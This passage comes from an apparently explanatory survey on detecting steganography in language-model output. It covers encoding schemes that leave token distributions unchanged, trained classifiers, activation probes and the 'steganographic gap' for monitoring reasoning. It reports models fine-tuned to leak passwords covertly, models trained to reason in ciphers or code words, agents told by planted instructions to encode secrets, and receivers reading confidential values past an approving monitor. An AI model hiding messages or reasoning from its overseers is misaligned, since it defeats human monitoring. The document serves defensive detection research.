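| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

To send a 0, Alice writes "mild". To send a 1, she picks among the other three words, choosing "warm" half the time. The bottom row matches honest sampling, so the choice is perfectly hidden, and Bob always learns the bit. Splitting each word's probability equally between the two rows would be just as secure, but Bob would learn nothing.

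The first table has an entropy of 1.75 bits and the second 2.75. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the general theorem that the perfectly secure methods that convey the most information are those whose coupling has the lowest possible entropy. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* says this method is probably computationally secure too, but notes that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues didn't rigorously prove it.

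### Which schemes keep the distribution

Yan and colleagues checked whether six schemes with security proofs leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step.

| Scheme | How it chooses a token | Distribution unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| ADG (2021) | The message picks one of several groups of tokens with similar total probabilities | No |
| Meteor (2021) | Encrypted message bits replace the sampler's random draw | No |
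| iMEC (2023) | A low-entropy coupling pairs blocks of the message with tokens | Yes |
| Discop (2023) | The message picks one of several rearranged copies of the distribution | Yes |
| SparSamp (2025) | The message shifts a pseudorandom number, which then picks the token | Yes |
| Rotation range coding (2026) | The message marks a point in a numerical range, which the tokens narrow down | Yes |

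*Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls ADG provably secure and reports "nearly perfect security" in experiments, but ADG matches the model exactly only when the groups have equal probabilities. The weather words divide evenly into "mild" and the other three, but the closest split for three words with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent is 40 to 60. A random message would still pick each group half the time, which adds 0.029 bits of relative entropy per choice, or 29 bits over 1,000 such choices.

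Huffman coding, an older method that gives shorter codes to more probable tokens, has the same weakness. It reproduces only probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so it would use the three words 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time.

Researchers disagree about Meteor partly because they apply different standards. Wang, Pang and colleagues give it their top security rating, which allows a small relative entropy, while Yan and colleagues require zero relative entropy. Wang, Pang and colleagues also present a newer scheme, ANStega, and prove that it preserves the model's distribution. ANStega adapts a data compression method and masks the message at each step with a cryptographic random number generator. They report that a similar scheme without the mask leaves detectable statistical traces.

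Making a message reliable can also make it easier to detect. Yan and colleagues compare six ways to prevent errors when Bob splits the text into different tokens from Alice's. Four eliminate these errors, but three of those change the distribution. The exception, SyncPool, can't hide any data if it must use the model's entire vocabulary.

Hidden messages were already difficult to detect in text from older models. *Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (2024) measured the trade-off between security and capacity for Llama-7B and found that the hidden channel would be slow in practice, but that a warden would have little chance of detecting it.

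### Rounding errors and other flaws

Security proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but software rounds numbers. Arithmetic coding, which treats the message as one long binary fraction, is especially sensitive to rounding. Wang, Pang and colleagues explain that it must convert the model's probabilities into whole numbers and repeatedly rescale them, which makes it hard to sample improbable tokens accurately. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* also identifies limited precision as a source of distortion, as do Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), who developed SparSamp.

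In the worst case, rare tokens disappear altogether. Suppose a program stores probabilities as multiples of 1/65,536, the smallest step that 16 bits allow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least 34,464 tokens must have a probability of zero. If the missing tokens together should make up 0.1 percent of the text, an inspector can look for their absence:

| Length of text | Honest texts with none of the missing tokens |
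|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0045% |

A 10,000-token text with none of the tokens this sender avoids would be strong evidence against honest sampling, but a 100-token text without them would be almost no evidence. The relative entropy is infinite at every length because honest text can contain those tokens, so Cachin's bound again permits perfect detection even when the text is too short to provide enough evidence for it.

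More precision makes the test much harder. With 32 bits, the smallest step is about one in 4.3 billion. Even if all 100,000 tokens fell below it, together they would make up less than one in 42,000 tokens of honest output. Even then, an inspector would need about 200,000 tokens of that output to have a 99 percent chance of seeing one. The test is also useless if the honest sampler's top-k or top-p cutoff removes the same tokens.

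According to *STEALTH* (2026), arithmetic coding reuses randomness from one token to the next and has no security proof. It is also vulnerable to rounding errors. Alice and Bob can remove most of the numerical differences between their copies of the model by running it with 64-bit numbers, but this takes much more computing power and doesn't make the message any harder to detect.

Rounding also limits what the inspector can detect. *STEALTH* notes that running a model with 16-bit numbers, or compressing its weights to eight or four bits, systematically changes its probabilities. An inspector who uses a different version of the model from the server's will therefore find small deviations even in text with no hidden message. These could easily cause a false alarm in a test for a message that adds only 0.001 bits of relative entropy per token. As with replay, the inspector should first calibrate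 the test on clean output from the same server.

Some flaws are easier to find because they don't involve word choice. Yan and colleagues report that, in current experiments, programs that hide messages usually stop as soon as the message is complete, even if the text breaks off unnaturally. Better software could avoid this flaw, but where it occurs, an inspector who has the model can check how probable an end token was at that point, and a reader without the model may notice an unfinished sentence.

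## Detectors trained on examples of hidden messages

A trained detector is a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of labeled examples to distinguish cover text from stego text. Unlike the statistical tests described so far, it needs only the text, not the probabilities of the model that wrote it or a close substitute. The inspector doesn't have to know in advance how cover text and stego text differ, and the detector may find differences that nobody thought to test for, though it is still subject to the limit set by relative entropy.

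### The standard experiment

Researchers usually start with a public collection of human writing. Of the 60 detection methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 used tweets, 43 used film reviews and 31 used American news articles. Sentences from the collection serve as cover text. To make stego text, researchers give a language model the opening words of these sentences, and an encoding program chooses the words that follow so that they carry random bits.

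The researchers then divide the texts into a training set and a test set. During training, the classifier scores each text, and a training program adjusts the classifier's weights so that stego texts score higher and cover texts lower. Any text that scores above a threshold counts as stego. The test set contains only texts that weren't used in training, usually half cover and half stego, so guessing is 50 percent accurate. The classifier scores each text separately and doesn't recover the message.

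### What different designs can notice

Yan and colleagues sort detectors by network type and by whether they build on a model already trained on other text. Most early detectors learned only from the cover and stego examples. Convolutional networks process a few neighboring words at a time, so they can detect odd phrases. Recurrent networks process text word by word and keep a running summary, which helps them detect words that don't fit earlier parts of the sentence. Graph networks link related words and pass information along the links, which can reveal patterns that span a whole text.

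Detectors based on BERT came to dominate the field over the following years. BERT learns normal usage from a large amount of ordinary text before being trained as a detector, and it interprets each word using the words on both sides. Large language models are trained on far more text and can also detect errors in facts or logic. Only five of the 60 methods can use a large language model, and the survey calls this approach underexplored.

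Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared several detector designs on the same data in *STLC-KG* (AAAI 2025). They trained GPT-2 on tweets, film reviews and news, and used it to hide 3.5 to 3.9 bits per word. Texts with hidden messages averaged 9 words for tweets, 24 for film reviews and 30 for news. They trained the detectors on 80 percent of the texts and tested them on the rest. The table gives each detector's accuracy, in percent, for messages hidden with arithmetic coding.

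| Detector | What it can use | Tweets | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Which words occur together | 65.6 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| Recurrent and convolutional network | Short phrases and links between distant words | 64.5 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| BERT | Each word in its context | 68.0 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| SeSy | Context and grammar | 70.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| SSM | Interactions between several features | 72.9 | 78.4 | 82.7 |
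| ChatGLM2-6B, fine-tuned | Fluency and meaning | 75.0 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B with ConceptNet | The same, plus relations between everyday words | 77.0 | 84.8 | 85.7 |

The language model ChatGLM2-6B beat the best older detector by only one to four percentage points. Adding ConceptNet, a public database of relationships between everyday words, gained about two more points. Results were slightly lower for ADG, the method that sorts tokens into groups with similar total probabilities. When the researchers mixed texts from both encoders, the full system's accuracy fell to between 70.7 and 80.1 percent.

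ConceptNet is meant to help detect contradictions. An encoder that lets random bits choose the words can produce a sentence that reads well but makes no sense. In one of the paper's examples, Steve Jobs presents new technology at the launch of the iPhone 5, which took place after his death. ConceptNet mainly covers ordinary words, not names, so the language model may have caught this contradiction instead. GPT-2 also makes such mistakes in text with no hidden message, and newer models make fewer of them, so contradictions are weaker evidence of a hidden message than they seem.

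### The instruction-tuned detectors of 2024

The first detectors built on fine-tuned language models appeared in 2024. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B and Bloomz-7B1 to read a text and answer in words whether it was steganographic. They used LoRA, which added 4.2 million trainable weights to Llama, less than 0.1 percent of the model's total. GPT-2 generated the texts with hidden messages (stego texts) using arithmetic coding, Huffman coding or ADG. Each combination of encoding method and text collection had 10,000 stego texts and 10,000 cover texts, 60 percent of which were used for training.

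After fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy was about 88 to 91 percent on film reviews and news, and 78 to 82 percent on tweets. The best of seven older detectors scored 71 to 82 percent and 67 to 72 percent, respectively. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored between 49 and 54 percent, so its general knowledge of language was not enough to detect hidden messages. When the researchers left out the question and trained the models to answer 0 or 1, Bloomz fell to 50 percent on one set of tweets, while Llama stayed at 80 percent.

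In *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a final layer to Llama2-7B that turns its internal representation of a text directly into a probability that the text hides a message, so the model doesn't need to answer in words. The detector needs no task description and reads each text only once. It took 14 minutes to train, compared with 34 for the design by Bai and colleagues, and was more accurate on every data set tested.

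### How payload and length affect accuracy

Tang and colleagues tested their detectors on text containing hidden messages. The detectors were 92 to 99 percent accurate on text from an older neural network that hid 5 bits per word. On text from a large language model fine-tuned on GPT-4's writing, they were 72 to 84 percent accurate at 2 bits per word and 69 to 75 percent accurate at 1 bit. The older network also wrote worse text, so its higher payload was not the only reason its messages were easier to detect.

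The comparison between 1 and 2 bits is cleaner because the same system wrote both sets of texts. In two of its three settings, doubling the payload raised the detectors' accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points. In the third, it lowered accuracy by almost three points. A larger payload usually makes a message easier to find, but detection also depends on how the encoder selects words.

Longer texts are easier to classify because they contain more evidence. The Llama and Bloomz detectors that Bai and colleagues trained were right on less than 80 percent of texts under 10 tokens and at least 90 percent of texts over 20 tokens. They made no mistakes on texts over 70 tokens, but the test probably contained few of these, since average lengths ranged from 9 to 28 tokens. Many of their errors involved short, fluent texts. One stego tweet, "Yep thats a good thing", contains almost no evidence for a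 reader to judge.

A sender can't fit a large secret into a single short text. At 2 bits per word, a 256-bit encryption key takes 128 words, or about 14 tweets of 9 words. An inspector who knows that the tweets come from the same account can combine their scores, but the experiments above scored each text separately.

### Transfer to new topics and encoders

A detector in use will have to classify texts that differ from its training set. In *REED*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of the three usual collections, such as tweets, and tested them on another, such as news. They used five encoders, with 10,000 cover and 10,000 stego texts in each training set. The stego texts averaged 10 to 23 words. Each collection had its own language model, so switching collections changed both the topic and the model that wrote the stego text.

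The study started with two detectors, SANet and CADA, that adapt to a new topic using unlabeled texts. SANet looks for features that behave similarly in the original and new collections. CADA comes from *Class-Aware Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Linguistic Steganalysis* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It first trains the detector to ignore features that reveal which collection a text came from. The detector then labels the new texts, and CADA retrains it on the labels it is most confident about, adding more in each round.

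REED adapts a detector to a new collection of texts without retraining it. The detector converts each text into a list of numbers, which it uses to classify the text. REED averages these lists over 1,000 training texts and over 1,000 texts from the new collection, then subtracts the difference between the averages from each new text's list. For example, if one of the numbers averages 2 points higher for the new news articles than for the training tweets, REED lowers that number by 2 for each article. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over all six changes of topic.

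| Encoder | Bits per word | SANet | SANet with REED | CADA | CADA with REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 3.5 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Huffman coding | 3.6–3.7 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| ADG | 5.1–5.4 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| Meteor | 2.5–2.6 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 66.2 | 73.0 |
| iMEC | 3.7–3.9 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

REED improved nine of the ten averages, but none rose much above 75 percent. ADG hid about twice as many bits per word as Meteor and was still harder to detect. GPT-2 generated the texts for Meteor and iMEC, while an older recurrent network generated the others, which may partly explain why ADG was harder to detect than Meteor.

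Detectors seem to lose less accuracy when the encoder changes than when the topic does. Bai and colleagues found that Llama lost almost no accuracy when trained on arithmetic coding and tested on ADG, or the reverse, but lost much more when the text collection changed. They then trained a more general detector on arithmetic-coded film reviews and Huffman-coded tweets, with an equal number of clean texts. It was right 77 to 82 percent of the time on news and 73 to 77 percent on a collection called Commonsense, neither of which it had seen in training.

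The general detector's false positive rate varied even more. It flagged 3.3 percent of clean texts in another collection of film reviews, 12.4 percent in news and 22.5 percent in Commonsense. An operator who sets the threshold using film reviews could therefore get nearly seven times as many false alarms when the topic changes.

Research on hidden messages in images has found the same weakness. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) kept the encoder fixed and changed only the source of the images. In one case, four detectors' F1 scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.24. The F1 score combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The study also found that detectors trained on hidden text often learned the traces of a particular encoder.

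The text experiments all used encoding software to hide the messages. A model that hides a message without such software, such as in the first letters of its sentences, would leave different traces, and high accuracy on arithmetic coding is weak evidence that a detector would notice them. Senders can also train their own systems to avoid detection. Three trained detectors averaged only 60.6 percent accuracy on text from one such system, described in *TI-StegoAlign* (2026). The paper also warns against comparing accuracies from different papers, because the models, payloads, detectors and test procedures differ.

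### Detecting the writer instead of the message

In the standard experiment, people write the cover texts and a model writes the stego texts. A classifier can therefore score well by recognizing machine writing, without detecting any effect of the hidden message. It may even use text length; in Lei and colleagues' data, cover tweets averaged 8 words and stego tweets 10 to 12.

Bai and colleagues' general detector flagged 76 percent of film reviews from Discop, an encoder absent from its training data. Discop leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the detector would also have flagged about 76 percent of GPT-2 reviews with no hidden message, unless the software had a flaw such as rounding errors.

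The detector flagged only 5.3 percent of the clean, human-written reviews. That figure may be too low because the test may have repeated some reviews from the training set, which used 10,000 clean film reviews, as many as the whole clean set the paper describes. The 65 percent accuracy for iMEC in the table has the same problem, since iMEC also leaves the probabilities unchanged. By contrast, the trained detectors in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* did no better than chance, as theory predicts when the cover text is honest output from the same model.

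On a chatbot service, a model writes every reply, so a detector of machine-written text would flag replies whether or not they contained hidden messages. It could be more useful on a site where nearly everyone writes their own posts, but many people now use AI to write, and most of them aren't hiding messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM*, whose own detector draws on methods for spotting machine-written text, warns that a detector that can spot such text can't be assumed to find hidden messages.

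An operator can avoid the problem by using its own model's ordinary replies as cover text. The replies with hidden messages should answer the same prompts at the same temperature and have similar lengths. A classifier can then succeed only by finding something the encoder changed. Accuracies would probably be lower than the published ones, especially for the better encoders, but the results would apply to the operator's service.

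### Balanced test sets

Test sets with equal numbers of clean and stego texts make alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. On film reviews, Bai and colleagues' Llama detector caught 91.3 percent of stego texts made with arithmetic coding and wrongly flagged about 12.6 percent of clean ones. In this balanced test, 88 percent of its alarms were correct, but if only one text in 1,000 contained a message, fewer than 1 percent would be.

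Balanced data can also cause errors in methods that adapt to new topics. REED subtracts the difference between the averages of the training texts and the new texts, treating it as the effect of the change of topic. But if half the training texts and almost none of the new texts contain messages, the difference also includes half the gap between cover and stego text. Subtracting it would move every clean text halfway toward the stego side and cause many false alarms. CADA has a similar weakness because it selects equal numbers of cover and stego texts when it retrains on its own labels. In traffic that is almost entirely clean, most of the texts it labels as stego would be clean.

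An operator can reduce this risk with REED by calculating both averages from clean texts only. This requires new texts that the operator knows are clean, such as replies from a trusted copy of the model.

### Asking a general model to look for messages

A general model can act as a detector without task-specific training if its prompt explains the task and gives some examples. Bai and colleagues compared their detectors with ChatGPT, giving it 32 labeled examples in its prompt. ChatGPT was right 49 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 91 percent for the fine-tuned Llama on the same kinds of text. ChatGPT also raised far too many false alarms. For film reviews with arithmetic coding, it caught 93 percent of stego texts but flagged about 60 percent of clean ones.

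A current model might do better than the ChatGPT of that time. But a prompted model judges a text by reading it, and small changes in word frequency are hard to detect that way. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can detect them even when every sentence looks normal.

Prompted models are better suited than trained detectors to content that looks out of place. The monitor that caught GPT-6 Astra's irrelevant mathematics in OpenAI's test worked without anyone collecting examples for it. A prompted model can also use the user's request and earlier messages, while the trained detectors described here take only a sentence or two as input.

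According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), most current checks for hidden messages in models' reasoning rely on informal signs, such as whether a trace looks illegible or suspicious to another model. Normal reasoning varies widely between models, so a trace that looks strange to the monitor may be ordinary for the model that wrote it. *NEST* (2026), a test of hidden reasoning, uses a monitor to measure the sender's skill and counts an attempt as successful only if the monitor misses it, so a weak monitor would make the models look better at hiding their reasoning.

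### The cost of data, retraining and use

The largest requirement is probably training data. Lei and colleagues needed 12,000 stego texts, including those for testing, for each of 15 combinations of encoder and collection, or 180,000 in total. Software can generate these texts with little effort, but only if the operator has the encoder. For an unknown code, the operator has to hope that a detector trained on other encoders will also detect it.

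Training a detector takes little compute. Bai and colleagues trained their general detector on 30,000 texts in nine hours with a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The operator would have to generate new examples, retrain the detector and measure the false positive rate again whenever a new model, a new kind of customer or a new encoder changed the text enough to reduce accuracy.

The computing time needed to check all traffic depends on the size of the detector. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the replies and a 7-billion-parameter detector reads them, the detector does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token. As in replay verification, reading finished text is also faster than generating it, so the check would add roughly 2 to 3 percent to the computing time. BERT is about 60 times smaller than that detector and would add very little, but it is less accurate.

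When the texts are short, the instructions and examples in a prompt can require more computation than the texts themselves. With film reviews of about 25 tokens, the 32 examples in ChatGPT's prompt would add about 800 tokens to every request. A service can reduce this overhead by storing the computation for the part of the prompt that stays the same, or by checking many texts in one request. It could save more computation by having a small classifier read every text and send only those it flags to a larger model, but any hidden message the classifier missed would never reach the larger model.

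## Looking inside the model and measuring what a reader gains

Text classifiers can find a hidden message only if it makes the text look different. Two other kinds of detector don't need a visible difference. One examines the model's internal computation, because a model that hides a message has to work out which words will carry it. The other tests whether a suspected receiver learns more from the text than another capable reader does.

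### How a linear probe works

For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes its list from the previous layer's list, and the final layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token.

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one fact from these numbers, such as whether the model is hiding a 0 or a 1. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

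score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the list has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. The probe's answer is 1, because the score is above 0.5.

To train the probe, an inspector runs the model on prompts for which the right answer is known and records the activations. The probe then learns its weights from these examples, as a text classifier does. The formula is kept simple because a more complex program might work out the answer by itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in an easily readable form.

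### Probes that look for a known secret

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) used probes to find models that an attacker has fine-tuned (trained further) to leak secrets. In the paper's scenario, a company downloads such a model and runs it on its own computers. When a prompt contains a password, the model hides it in a normal-looking reply by choosing each word from one of two groups, which stand for 0 and 1. If the company publishes the reply, an attacker who knows the groups can read the password.

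Comparing the model's token probabilities with those of the original may not reveal the attack, because harmless fine-tuning changes them too. Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 50 percent and the word needed for the message 30 percent. Under greedy decoding, the altered model only has to make the second word slightly more likely than the first, with both at about 40 percent. This adds about 0.038 bits of relative entropy at that position, which the researchers say is much less than fine-tuning normally causes.

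The probe experiment used 1,000 four-letter secrets, each added to a simple request such as writing a short story. The probes read activations recorded at four layers while the model wrote 32 tokens. They were trained on 800 replies and tested on the other 200. One type of probe predicted each of the 32 hidden bits. At the last layer, it was right 95 to 100 percent of the time for most altered models, compared with about 60 percent for the originals. But to train it, an inspector must know which words stand for 0 and which for 1, and anyone who knows that can read the message directly.

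The other type of probe needs only the secret. A model represents each letter as a list of numbers, and this probe predicts the lists for the secret's letters from the activations for the whole reply. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.51 on the altered model and 0.18 on the original.

The paper's summary says that probes detect the secret with up to 33 percent higher accuracy in fine-tuned models than in the original base models. It doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but only the latter fits the detailed results. In one test, accuracy for single bits was 67 percent in the base model and 99 percent in the fine-tuned one, a difference of 32 percentage points but a relative increase of 48 percent. The rise from 0.18 to 0.51 is a difference of 0.33, but in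 relative terms the score almost tripled.

Westphal and colleagues tested whether the probes depend on a readable message by training control models to scramble the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The probe that looks for the secret's letters still scored higher on these models than on the originals, except for one version of Ministral 8B. The probe for single bits worked in only three of eight cases.

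In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues turned the second type of probe into a test with a fixed threshold. They fine-tuned five models to leak four-character passwords. For each layer, they set the threshold at a score that the original model would exceed 5 percent of the time. They counted a model as detected only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they tested. They ran the test once with a linear probe and once with a small neural network.

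| Altered model | Replies that carried the whole password | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | Detected | Detected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | Detected | Missed |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | Detected | Detected |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | Missed | Detected |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | Detected | Detected |

Each probe missed one model, but together they detected all five. After further training, neither probe detected any of the five models, though all of them still leaked passwords. The probes worked again when the researchers used a much narrower range of test prompts.

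The thresholds come from the original models, not from models fine-tuned for an innocent purpose, so a company that has adapted a model for customer service, for example, can't assume the false positive rate will be 5 percent.

### Probes that recognize encoding in general

A probe for a known secret is useful for inspecting a model before release, because the inspector can plant the secrets. To check real replies, an operator needs a probe that recognizes when a model is encoding data, whatever the data is. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on eight ways of encoding data and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had served as the test. The encodings included hexadecimal code, the first letters of lines, word lengths and chains of synonyms.

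Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with encoded data scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for each of eight models. The weakest single result was 0.762, for Mistral 7B on data hidden in the paraphrasing of a story. When the same model only read the finished texts, the AUC was 0.094 lower. Some of the evidence therefore seems to exist only in the computation that produces the text. Most of it was still in the text itself, which is unsurprising because encodings such as hexadecimal are easy to see.

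The researchers also tested a monitor on 126 scenarios involving AI agents. In 81 of them, a document contained planted instructions to encode a password and send it out. The monitor reached an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.518 for a test based on perplexity. One part of the monitor, a reading taken before the model writes anything, reached 0.913 on its own. It indicates whether the model is about to encode the data itself or pass the job to a tool. The probe that follows the reply as the model writes it reached only 0.677. The evidence that probes can find hidden text in realistic agent work is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

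The probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 test prompts unrelated to encoding. On harmless requests that involved encoding, such as a question about how a code works, its false alarm rate was 0 percent for Qwen 7B, 18.8 percent for Mistral 7B and 100 percent for Phi-3.5. An operator would have to measure this rate for each model before relying on the probe.

### The steganographic gap

The second kind of detector measures how much a text helps a reader, regardless of how the text was produced. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, first published in February 2026, starts from the idea that people and models hide messages for a purpose, so a useful message should improve the receiver's decisions. An inspector can give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted reader, a model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and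 compare how much it improves each one's decisions.

The inspector first chooses a task with known answers and a way to score decisions, such as accuracy. Let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is

Δ = [U_receiver(with text) − U_receiver(without)] − [U_trusted(with text) − U_trusted(without)].

Suppose a model writes a company's public newsletter, and the inspector suspects that the newsletter also reveals which secret merger talks will succeed. In the test cases, half of the talks succeed, so without the newsletter both readers predict the outcome correctly 50 percent of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90 percent of the time and the trusted reader 60 percent. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the trusted reader 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 30/40 = 0.75, which means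 that three-quarters of the receiver's gain is unavailable to the trusted reader.

If the trusted reader had also reached 90 percent, the gap would be zero. The newsletter would still leak the secret, but openly enough for any capable reader to notice. Subtracting each reader's score without the text matters when one reader starts with an advantage. If the receiver improves from 70 to 90 percent and the trusted reader improves from 50 to 70 percent, both gain 20 points and the gap is zero.

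The gap doesn't measure the number of hidden bits. The newsletter can produce a 30-point gap with less than one hidden bit per case, while a thousand hidden bits unrelated to mergers would produce no gap. Because the method doesn't compare the text with ordinary text, it can in principle detect distribution-preserving encoding, which no statistical test of the text can detect.

### Experiments with the gap

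The researchers first checked the gap measure on text where they controlled what was hidden. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on mathematics, science and coin-tracking problems. It then acted as the receiver and answered using the original reasoning. A second copy, the trusted reader, got the same reasoning with some words in a simple cipher. The normalized gap rose from 0 to 1 as the share of ciphered words rose from none to all.

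They then trained small models to use code words while tracking a coin through a series of flips. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another also used "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model was the receiver of its own reasoning, which it read back, and the other models served as trusted readers.

| Code words the receiver uses | Code words the trusted reader knows | Normalized gap |
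|---|---|---|
| Four | The same four | About 0 |
| Four | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |

In each of the second and fourth rows, the trusted reader doesn't know two of the words, but the gaps are very different. An inspector therefore has to measure a trusted reader's understanding rather than estimate it by counting unknown words. Giving the trusted reader more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because the reader worked out the code more often.

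A stronger model isn't always a better trusted reader. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a secret trigger, then compared how well different readers could find the trigger in the reasoning. The gap grew with more cipher training. It was smaller when the trusted reader was another GPT-4.1 model than when it was the newer GPT-5, possibly because related models can read each other's ciphers more easily.

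One test produced no positive gap even though the text carried extra information. A model that summarized loan applications learned to use a negative tone for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, and a positive tone for Welsh applicants, who were always accepted. With the summaries, both this model and the original model without this training predicted about 88 percent of the decisions correctly. Any capable reader could use the tone as a code, so the summaries contained no hidden message under this definition.

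In a harder version of the loan test, the researchers trained models to reveal nationality in six specific ways. Nationality again determined every decision, while an applicant's finances predicted only about 70 percent of them. The receiver was right every time, so the gap in this table is 100 percent minus the trusted reader's accuracy.

| How the summary revealed nationality | Trusted reader's accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
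|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lowercase | 48% | 52 |
| Numbers or dashes in lists | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 |
| Neutral summary, or one with invented risk categories | 52% | 48 |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 72% | 28 |

A trusted reader that knows only the finances should score about 70 percent, so the expected gap is about 30 points. The 52-point gap for headings was too high because the unfamiliar style of those summaries led the trusted reader to accept nearly everyone. Its accuracy rose to 65 percent when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. The invented risk categories misled the trusted reader, and rewriting didn't help, so the researchers consider the larger gap for those categories real. In all six cases, they had trained the receiver themselves and knew that it could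 read the code.

### What the inspector needs

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have both, but customers who use a model over the internet usually have neither. Measuring the gap between the two readers doesn't require activations, but the inspector has to capture the text, show it to both readers, and observe the receiver's decisions somewhere they can do no harm.

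Probes for a known secret also need a clean model for comparison. Any model given the secret in its prompt will have some information about the secret in its activations, even if the model hides nothing. When Westphal and colleagues kept the request the same and varied only the secret, their probes recovered a lot of information from the original models too. A company that downloads a modified model can often get the original as well. A developer that suspects its own model of hiding messages may have only earlier versions to compare it with, and those might already do the same.

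The gap is measured with a trusted reader in place of the clean model, and that reader must be as capable as the receiver. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* gives an example in which the text is just a noisy hint about a yes-or-no question. A receiver who uses the hint well is right 69 percent of the time and a trusted reader who can't use it is right 50 percent, so the gap is 19 points even though nobody has hidden anything. Comparing several trusted readers helps, because a gap that remains with the most capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden message.

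The inspector must also have a specific suspicion to decide which secret to plant or which task to use to measure the gain. In one experiment, ciphered reasoning showed almost no gap when the task was to find the answer to a mathematics problem, because the cipher left the numbers readable, but the same reasoning showed a large gap when the task was to tell whether the model had mentioned being tested. A hidden message can leave no gap if it is irrelevant to the chosen task, if it becomes useful only later, or if the receiver deliberately does badly on the test. The researchers proved that no finite list of tasks can detect every message, but adding a task can reduce the number missed and never increases it.

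Measuring the gap requires a good model of the receiver. This is easiest when a model sends messages to itself, because the developer can run the same model on its own reasoning trace. When one agent writes to another, the inspector needs a copy of the receiving agent with its full history. In *Despite Instructions*, receivers used their history to read a confidential value in messages that a monitor had approved. If the message is meant for an outside accomplice with a secret key, the inspector has no receiver to test and can't measure the gap.

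### Reaching messages from the model, and the cost

Both methods can detect a message that the model itself sends, which replay can't. A probe examines the computation behind the probabilities, and the gap measures the effect of the finished text, so neither depends on how the sampler chose the tokens. Random sampling may not garble such a message much. When Westphal and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, the share of correct hidden bits changed by 0.4 percentage points on average.

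Probes are a poor defense against a compromised server, because the model's activations may contain no trace of a message that the server adds when it picks the tokens. An operator who distrusts both the model and the server needs replay as well as probes.

Running a probe takes almost no compute. At one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. The operator has to save the activations as the model writes or recompute them later from the full prompt and reply. Revankar and colleagues trained their probes on just 100 to 200 examples for each encoding, and a version that needed no probe training had an AUC only 0.02 to 0.05 lower.

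Measuring the gap takes far more computing, because both readers have to answer many questions with and without the text. In their standard setup, the researchers generated five reasoning traces per question and sampled ten answers from each reader for every trace. They also sampled ten answers from each reader without a trace, for a total of 120 answers per question, or 120,000 for a test of 1,000 questions. The answers were at most 10 tokens long, but each trace could have up to 1,200.

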